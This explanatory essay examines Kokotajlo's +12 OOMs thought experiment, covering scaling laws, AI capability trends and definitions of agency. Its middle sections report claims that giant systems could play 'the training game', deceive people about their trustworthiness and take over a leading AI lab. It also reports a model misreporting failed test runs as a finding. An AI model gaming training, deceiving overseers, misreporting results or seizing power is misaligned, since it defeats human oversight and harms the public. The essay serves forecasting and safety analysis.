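# A hypothetical very large AI system: its agency, its capability, its power to take over, and why these are hard to predict

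## The imagined system and the question it raised

A hypothetical very large artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that people could build with existing methods if they had vastly more computing power. Forecasters imagine what such a system could do to separate the progress that comes from more computing from the progress that comes from better ideas. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a version with a trillion times the computing power available at the time. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so twelve of them make a trillion.) Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, thought that several of the systems people could build with that much power would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

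A reader of the post asked how such a system could take control of a leading AI lab, speed up AI research or do a large share of the economy's work. The reader did not think Kokotajlo was wrong, but found it hard to tell any story in which these things happened. It was unclear how much the system would behave like an agent, how capable it would be, and what actions it could use.

### Two real systems and how they learned

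The imagined systems are larger versions of real neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text or an image as numbers, multiplies and adds them, and produces a guess. Training sets the parameters, without anyone writing the network's knowledge in by hand. For each example, the computer compares the guess with the right answer, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the guess, and makes all those changes.

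GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned by next-word prediction. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The text itself contains the right answer, so almost any writing can be used for training. A network that can continue a cookery book, a court judgment and a computer program must store some information about cooking, law and programming in its parameters. To get GPT-3 to translate a sentence or answer a question, people wrote a prompt, an opening passage whose likely continuation was the translation or the answer.

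DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. The network first imitated recordings of human players. It then played a huge number of matches against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that had led to wins. By 2019 it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. Training scored AlphaStar on the outcome of a whole match, which involved thousands of decisions, whereas GPT-3 was scored on one guess at a time.

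Training each system took roughly 10^23 FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

### A trillion times more computing

In Kokotajlo's story, a "Compute Fairy" visits the Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion (10^12) times faster, with memory and data connections to match. Researchers then have five years to use these computers, but only with the ideas that real researchers had by 2020. DeepMind, which had 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar, now has 10^35.

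Kokotajlo used the fairy to isolate one question, whether more computing would be enough by itself to produce transformative AI. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* defines this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kokotajlo wrote the post as part of a study of AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute. His target was a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, which starts from an estimate of how much computing it would take to train transformative AI with current knowledge. He put the chance of getting transformative AI in the fairy's world at 90 per cent, and read Cotra's model as implying about 50 per cent.

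OmegaStar is Kokotajlo's enlarged version of AlphaStar. AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, the connections between nerve cells. OmegaStar is ten million times bigger, about the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimates that a network of that size would need at most 10^30 FLOP to play StarCraft as well as AlphaStar. He then adds every other game on Steam, an online shop with some 30,000 games, and gives OmegaStar as much time on each as AlphaStar had on one. The total is 3 x 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34. He hopes that so large a network would learn general skills that carry over between games, instead of a separate skill for each one.

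Besides playing games, OmegaStar uses the rest of the budget to read the internet and predict the next word, fill in covered-up words and pieces of images, and predict the later parts of videos. Kokotajlo also connects it to a chat service through which billions of people talk to it and play with it, and adds one more game, to keep those users engaged.

His second system is a giant next-word predictor that he called GPT-7, an imagined model and not any product of that name. It has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points drawn from the world's text, audio and video. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per data point. The network uses one multiplication and one addition to make its guess, and the computer uses about four more operations to work out the corrections.

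| | Parameters | Data points | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75 x 10^11 | 3 x 10^11 | about 3 x 10^23 |
| Imagined GPT-7 | 10^17 | 10^17 | 6 x 10^34 |
| Increase | about 570,000 times | about 330,000 times | about 190 billion times |

Kokotajlo gives the cost as 10^34, a tenth of the budget. By his own rule it is closer to six tenths.

The trained predictor is only one part of the system Kokotajlo calls Amp(GPT-7). Members of the public write a library of functions, each a prompt that gets GPT-7 to do one job, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones, drafting a plan for a goal, picking the most promising option from a list, running a web search, or clicking a link. One function creates a new version of GPT-7 and trains it further on chosen data. Functions can call other functions. To check an article, for instance, one call divides it into paragraphs, others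 pull out the factual claims, others write a search query for each claim, and others compare the results with the claims. Kokotajlo calls this arrangement a bureaucracy. The largest bureaucracies would run in a continuous loop, taking in news, writing notes to themselves, making plans and carrying them out. Each call would pass a text file stating the goal to the next. At that point, he writes, the bureaucracy would be an agent in its own right, even though each of its parts only predicts text.

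He searches for the best bureaucracy instead of designing it. He would start with 50,000 of them, give them an internet connection and let each make 100 million calls, which is about three years of thought if a call counts as a second. He would then copy the best performers and repeat the process for 50,000 generations. The whole search takes 2.5 x 10^17 calls, or 1.5 x 10^35 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter. Running a network without training it takes closer to two FLOP per parameter, and at that rate training and search together total just over 10^35. A bigger problem is that the estimate allows only one token per call. Writing out a hundred-token plan in each call would take a hundred times as much compute, so to use the same compute the search would have to shrink to something like 5,000 bureaucracies over 5,000 generations. That is still an enormous search, but nobody knows how many generations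 it would need.

The post has three more proposals: Crystal Nights, which breeds intelligent creatures in a simulated world; Skunkworks, which designs machines by testing huge numbers of variants in simulation; and Neuromorph, which runs simulated brains modelled on scans of a real one.

### The exchange under the post

All of this describes how to build and train the systems, with very little about what they would do to the world. Kokotajlo conceded this to a reviewer, writing that he had "just described how they were trained" and left the conclusions to his readers, mostly for lack of space. He was also uneasy about publishing sketches of powerful AI, and had chosen twelve orders of magnitude over six partly so that the sketches would be less like anything people could actually build.

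The reader who raised the question liked the method and agreed that very large systems could probably do impressive things, but could not see how OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform the world. Someone who does not know why a system at 10^35 FLOP would be transformative has no good way to judge whether one at 10^30 would be.

Kokotajlo replied that he thought both systems would be APS systems, a term from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The letters stand for three properties. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power to whoever does them well, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion. Agentic planning means that it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with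 reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. A chess program plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

More specifically, he claimed that the systems could play "the training game", which means behaving in whatever way earns a good score because they recognise that they are in training. They could deceive people into thinking they were trustworthy or incapable of anything truly dangerous. They would probably have "powerbase ability". Once they, their variants and the things they built were widely used, they could automate a significant fraction of the economy and greatly speed up AI research.

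Kokotajlo did not define powerbase ability in his answer. The reader took it to mean the ability to take control of a leading AI lab, and Kokotajlo did not correct this. *Why agents are powerful* (Kokotajlo, 2022) has an example that helps show why a lab would be the base. He imagines an AI agent that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person and cannot process images, but whose makers own enough computers to run 100,000 copies of it. The copies pool what they learn, and soon know more about strategy and persuasion than any group of people opposing them. They then neutralise their nearest opponents and gather more computing power. The agent's success depends largely on the lab's computers, because without them it would be one slow learner. But the example does not explain how the copies neutralise their opponents, which the reader would want to know.

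Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. This report adds the condition that people cannot take the power back. An AI system that controlled a lab would not yet have taken over in this sense, because it would still face courts, police and armies. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date to forecast is the point of no return, when people lose most of their influence over the future, and that it could come long before any AI system holds dominating power. In one of his scenarios, which doesn't require an AI system to take control of a lab, AI persuasion tools split the public into entrenched camps that can no longer consider the risk seriously.

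Kokotajlo's answer moves quickly between these terms, but they describe different kinds of thing, so each step from one to the next needs its own argument. "Transformative" describes an effect on the world, and "APS" describes the make-up of a system. "Powerbase ability" is something the system could do if it tried, and "takeover" is an outcome. Skunkworks might transform industry without containing an agent, and an APS system might run in a laboratory that it has no way to take over.

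The reader didn't "really disagree" about those steps but felt "uncertain", and would "struggle to tell a story" about how OmegaStar could automate much of the economy, speed up AI research or take over a lab. The reader was "deeply uncertain" about how "agent-y" OmegaStar would be, meaning how far its behaviour could be explained by its choosing actions for their effect on some goal. The reader was also unsure how capable it would be, meaning what it could do when set to do it, and what kinds of actions it could use to take over if it wanted to and was capable enough. Researchers use the term affordances for the actions that a system's tools, permissions and surroundings leave open to it. The post mentions a few, since OmegaStar talks to billions of people, and the GPT-7 bureaucracies have an internet connection and a function for training new versions of GPT-7. However, the post doesn't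 explain how OmegaStar could get from chatting with users to controlling the company that runs it.

The reader suggested that Kokotajlo write those steps down, perhaps as a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, his year-by-year forecast from 2021. He agreed that it would be valuable and said he had not made it a priority. A sequel of sorts came in 2025, when he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read. In the meantime he offered the reader a way to reason about the matter, in four steps:

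1. Work out which skills and properties would combine to make an APS system. His own list was agency, reasoning and situational awareness, and maybe persuasion, deception and hacking.
2. Ask whether the training process rewards those skills, so that a network which develops them scores better and training reinforces them.
3. Ask whether the model is big enough to develop them in principle.
4. Ask whether it trains for long enough that it probably will in practice.

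Kokotajlo did not work through the steps for either system. On the second step, OmegaStar's training would reward some deception, because Steam sells games of bluff such as *Among Us*, in which a hidden impostor wins by lying to the other players. It is less clear whether training would reward situational awareness. Hardly any game rewards a player for knowing that it is a neural network in a company's data centre, although a network that also reads the internet would come across plenty of text about both. On the third step, OmegaStar's being the size of a human brain is an encouraging sign if a parameter does about as much as a synapse, which is a guess.

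The test addresses two of the reader's three doubts, agency and capability. The third, the power to take over, is about the system's surroundings. We can know what a network has learned without knowing which accounts it can log into, who reads its output, or whether anyone can switch it off.

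## Capability: what more computing power does and does not tell us

Kokotajlo's case that OmegaStar and GPT-7 would be highly capable rested on trends in smaller systems. In an exchange with Carlsmith, he wrote that we could learn various things about the enlarged systems "simply by drawing straight lines on graphs". He also admitted that he had never spelled the argument out, even to his own satisfaction. Spelled out, it has three premises:

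1. A network's prediction error falls smoothly as it gets more parameters, data and computing.
2. As the error falls, the network gains skills, including some that nobody set out to teach it.
3. A system with enough skills, at a high enough level, is transformative.

Graphs of the gains from more computing power mostly show prediction error. Other evidence is needed to predict what skills a system will have, and how those skills would change the world.

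### How prediction error falls

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains prediction error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the network assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The error is the natural logarithm of that probability, without its minus sign. The average error over every token in a long text is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

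No network can reach zero loss, because text is not fully predictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect reader can only guess. So the loss has a minimum above zero, and training can only remove the part above that minimum.

A scaling law is a formula that estimates a network's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The best-known one dates from 2022 and is now a piece of history, since labs have changed their methods a great deal since then. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 networks, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a bigger one called Chinchilla. Their formula is:

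L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the minimum loss, the next term is the error from having too small a network, and the last is the error from having too little data.

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), recovered the data from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, with 482 / N^0.348 and 2085 / D^0.366 for the other terms. Putting GPT-3 and the imagined GPT-7 into both versions gives these results:

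| | GPT-3, 2022 formula | GPT-7, 2022 formula | GPT-3, 2024 refit | GPT-7, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Error from limited size | 0.061 | 0.0007 | 0.059 | 0.0006 |
| Error from limited data | 0.251 | 0.0071 | 0.132 | 0.0013 |
| Total error above the floor | 0.31 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.01 | 1.82 |

By the 2022 formula, a 190-billion-fold increase in computing power cuts the total loss by only 15 per cent, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5 to 18.3 per cent. The same change cuts the part of the error that training can remove to a fortieth of what it was. The improvement can therefore sound very small or close to perfection, depending on the measure, and we can't tell from either which skills GPT-7 would have.

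A small fall in the loss could reflect a new ability or just slightly better prediction of common words, because the loss is an average over all tokens and some tokens matter much more than others. Suppose a mathematical proof is a thousand tokens long and its difficulty lies in ten of them. If a network raises the probability it gives each of those ten from 1 to 50 per cent, its average loss on the proof falls by 0.039. Raising the probability of every token by a twenty-fifth, say from 50 to 52 per cent, would reduce the loss by the same amount, but hardly anyone would notice the difference.

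Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-7's error would be about a quarter of GPT-3's. This does not fit the table, whether "error" means the total loss or only the loss above the floor. A quarter of the total loss would be 0.5, which is far below the floor, while the loss above the floor falls to a fortieth. His figure does match an older scaling law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. That law had no floor, and the loss fell by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing, so twelve such increases would reduce it to about a quarter.

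The refit shows that we should put little trust in any of these numbers at GPT-7's size. The two versions agree almost exactly on GPT-3, but on GPT-7 they differ by 0.12, which is fifteen times the removable error that the 2022 formula predicts for it. GPT-7 would have about six million times as many parameters as the largest network in the original experiments, so a tiny difference in the fitted exponents or the floor outweighs everything else in the prediction. These formulas also apply only to networks that predict text, so we can't use them to predict how OmegaStar's play would improve.

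More recent data supports the claim that predictors keep improving, but not that they improve at a steady rate. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so the values can't be compared with the 2.00 and 1.70 above.

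A scaling law relates loss to computing, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead, which would show whether the recent drop in loss came from more computing or better methods. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI has admitted using only a small amount of test data.

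### From lower error to new skills

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether skills appear suddenly as networks grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists tasks on which smaller networks did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, and then the scores jumped. If skills arrive this way, a straight line through the small networks' scores would not have predicted the jump.

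Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A network that gets each token right half the time will score 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per token it will score 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will score 60 per cent. The network can therefore improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic scores mostly became gradual increases.

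All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, but knowing this helps forecasters less than it seems. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a computer program with one wrong line may not run at all. Giving partial credit can show the steady improvement, but this is useful for forecasting only if someone knew beforehand which skill to measure, how to give partial credit for it, and how much partial credit makes the skill usable. We can do that for arithmetic, but nobody has such a test for running a company or planning a long research project.

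Some skills also improved much less than others. Carlsmith pointed this out to Kokotajlo, citing DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, a network with 280 billion parameters. Size had helped Gopher less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other subjects, and it did worse than smaller networks on some tests. DeepMind's researchers thought scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical reasoning. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both expected the trends in language models to continue through several more tenfold increases. They disagreed about whether a system that predicted text superbly and got top marks on multiple-choice tests would also be an APS system.

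Pachocki is more confident about the link between prediction and skill. He thinks most AI methods are ways of using an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the loss values he gave. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent, and the model with the mathematics results gave it 47 per cent.

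Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, replied that nobody had predicted where on that axis each capability would fall. Lower loss may well bring more skill in general, so this doesn't refute Pachocki. But someone told in 2022 that a network would reach 0.76 couldn't have worked out that it would do new mathematics, and the imagined GPT-7 is much further from anything we have measured.

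### Measuring skill against people

Another approach is to estimate how far a model moves through the range of human ability as computing power grows, rather than how far its loss falls. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried this in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing, so a new training method that gets the same result from half the FLOP doubles the effective compute. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession, while also allowing three times as many copies that each run 1.25 times as fast. He says the estimate has "huge error bars".

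Part of his evidence comes from exams. Effective compute grew perhaps ten to thirty times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test, but only 0.5 higher on the SAT's reading and mathematics sections. In competitive programming, he found that each successive OpenAI model improved by about one standard deviation, and OpenAI had said that one of these steps used ten times more computing. He got larger figures from the relation between brain size and IQ in people (two to six standard deviations) and from AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go (two to four).

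Standard deviations become harder to picture as they increase. In a profession of two million people, someone two above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone five above is just ahead of everyone else. Someone six above would be the best in the profession across 500 copies of the Earth, and someone seven above the best across 400,000. Greenblatt thinks the limit of human variation is somewhere between seven and nine, however many Earths we search.

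Ideas stay fixed in Kokotajlo's story, so a trillion times more computing also means twelve tenfold increases in effective compute. At 1.2 standard deviations each, they add up to more than fourteen. Even a model that began as a median professional would leave the human range after six to seven and a half of the twelve steps. Beyond that, the number no longer corresponds to any possible person. Greenblatt makes the same point about Go, where programs may be so strong that no number of Earths would produce a human who could beat them. Matches can settle who is better at Go, but there is no similar way to find out what fourteen standard deviations would mean in politics or management, or whether anything useful would remain to be gained by then.

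Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has a unit that stays the same size all the way up, as a degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. Whether a graph of capability shows a straight line therefore depends partly on how someone chose to number the axis.

### The early answers

In a later discussion, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate for a trillion times more computing from 90 to 80 per cent, to try to allow for sceptics and for things he had not thought of. Cotra's model gives 50 per cent because its midpoint is at about twelve extra orders of magnitude, or a trillion times more. According to Kokotajlo, she also found 80 per cent plausible but was adjusting her numbers downwards to allow for bias and the unknown. Carlsmith's estimate was 65 per cent.

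Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said 70 per cent. He gave a 90 per cent chance that transformative AI was possible in some sense with that much computing. If it was, he gave an 80 per cent chance that researchers would adapt their methods to the extremely rapid growth in their computing budget and build it within five years. The product of the two is 72 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that a failure to adapt in time should not count, because he wanted to know whether existing ideas were enough. Christiano's answer to Kokotajlo's question was therefore also close to 90 per cent.

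None of these people had a formula for predicting transformation from FLOP. Their numbers differ partly because they were answering slightly different questions, and partly because they discounted by different amounts for what they might have missed.

Another commenter in the discussion with Christiano was more doubtful about GPT-7 itself, arguing that nearly all the remaining error of a predictor that large would be noise in the text, so training it further would cost a lot and gain very little. The 2022 formula later supported this, putting the floor at 99.5 per cent of GPT-7's loss. The commenter expected people to "do something smarter instead". Kokotajlo answered that he cared less about the predictor than about the bureaucracies people would build on it and its further training by reinforcement learning.

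### A billionth of the computing

People did find smarter ways to build capable models than just adding computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train each of most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic after working on the 2020 scaling law and is now its chief science officer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That is at most a few hundred times the computing power used to train GPT-3, and at most a billionth of the 10^35 FLOP in Kokotajlo's story.

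Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that they used more. For one version of Fable, he considers a figure of 3 x 10^26, which is still more than eight orders of magnitude below 10^35.

Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, a broad term for improvements in how networks are built and trained. One example is the mixture of experts, a network divided into parts, only a few of which run for any given token, so that it can store more without using more computation per token. Algorithms like this make it hard to separate computing power from ideas, which Kokotajlo's fairy was meant to do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations have little effect on small networks, or even make them worse, and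 help only large ones. In his illustration, with made-up numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. An idea that looked useless in 2020 might therefore have worked very well on the fairy's computers.

Greenblatt estimates that better methods and more computing together increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. If that rate had held from 2020 to 2026, effective compute would have grown by about seven of the twelve orders of magnitude. This comparison is loose because it treats growth that came mostly from better methods as equal to growth in raw computing.

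Reinforcement learning made a large difference that the loss doesn't capture. Labs measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, with the model writing out long attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Kaplan compared the models' pretraining loss with their scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists these values for OpenAI's models:

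| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best predictor of the four, but o3 scores twelve points higher. GPT-4o and o1 predict equally well, but their scores differ by more than fifteen points, about as much as Anthropic's own models had been gaining in a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. A fifteen-point gap is not small, but smaller differences may not mean much because Anthropic did not run every model under the same test conditions.

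o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which means that they write out their working at length before they answer. This uses more computing at run time, each time someone asks a question, and lets the model try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The loss leaves this out as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The research group couldn't say how much was due to reinforcement learning and how much to computing at run time, since labs increased both in the same few months.

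Progress sped up at different times at different companies, which is some evidence that new training methods were responsible. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. One explanation is that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, though some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with its research.

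Pachocki could still be right about prediction. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. A better predictor gives the later stages more to work with, which fits with OpenAI's mathematical results arriving after its models' loss began to fall quickly. But Kokotajlo's original question is still open, because nobody has used 10^35 FLOP with the ideas of 2020. We do know that 10^26 FLOP with the ideas of 2026 achieves much more than anyone could have predicted from the scaling laws of 2020 or 2022.

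### Brilliant at some things, below standard at others

Greater size had done little for Gopher in mathematics, but the most striking success of later models came there. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Claude had found the proof with Alpöge guiding the approach (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of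 the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. The leading model differs even between mathematics and programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

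METR has tracked progress in programming by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the figures up to GPT-5, and METR's later estimates continue the series:

| Model | Released | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
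| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss, but GPT-5.2 could complete tasks about ninety times as long. Longer tasks require more reliability. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right will complete a 69-step task half the time, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right will complete a 693-step task equally often. So a model can become able to complete tasks ten times as long by removing most of its already rare mistakes.

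By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". By then models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to tell whether the work is done.

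Ordinary office work often has neither. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Staff would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

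In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the tested models could do. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

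A second round followed in November, the same month as the Riemann proof. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model, averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

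The argument that a system with many skills will be transformative is weakest when the system can do only part of a task. A model that meets 82 per cent of the requirements doesn't save 82 per cent of the work, because someone still has to find the errors, and the missing parts may be the hardest. But the gain can also come all at once. Epoch AI dropped the task of making basic charts from its study because Fable 5.1 now usually gets them right on the first try, and Epoch's staff have begun to automate that part of their daily work.

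## Agency: what it means and whether training would produce it

Agency is the degree to which we can explain a system's behaviour by its choosing actions for their effect on some goal. It is easy to confuse with four other properties. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it to do it. Autonomy means acting without a fresh request for every step. Persistence means keeping to a goal over time and after interruptions. Strategic awareness, from Carlsmith's APS definition, means understanding what power over people would make possible. A system can have any of these with little or no agency, and an agent can lack any of them:

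| Property | Has it, with little or no agency | Lacks it, but is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins | A chess program that picks every move in order to win but loses to beginners |
| Autonomy | A garden sprinkler that runs on a timer all summer | A chess program that waits for someone to press a key before each move |
| Persistence | A script that restarts a backup whenever it fails | A toddler who reaches for one toy and forgets it on seeing another |
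| Strategic awareness | A text predictor that can describe what an AI could do with control of a company's servers | A mouse looking for cheese |

Evidence that a system is capable is not evidence that it is an agent, because a pure predictor of mathematical text could in principle write out a great proof without pursuing any goal.

### Four ways to recognise an agent

Every machine follows the laws of physics, so its behaviour can always be explained without mentioning goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in talking about goals when this helps us predict what a system will do. He used the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires.

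*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the idea to a stone, a thermostat and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network is a huge list of numbers with no obvious pattern, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

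The three researchers turned this comparison into a calculation. A device explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input, while an agent explanation consists of a goal and the actions that would serve it. The observer starts with even odds, calculates the probability of the system's behaviour under each kind of explanation, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule. For example, if the system's path across a room has a probability of one in 1,000 under the agent explanations and one in 9,000 under the device explanations, the probability that the system is an agent is 90 per cent.

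In the experiments, the system was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed more than 10^14 different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons, and could switch to a different balloon on the way as long as it did so rarely. Some paths were a better fit for a device, and others for an agent.

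This method looks only at what a system did, but a result can be accidental, as when a rock stops the water in a pipe because it happens to be the right size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

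The main example is a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 x 0.9 + 0.25 x 0.1), and one that chooses left finds it 30 per cent of the time. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left is an agent by this definition.

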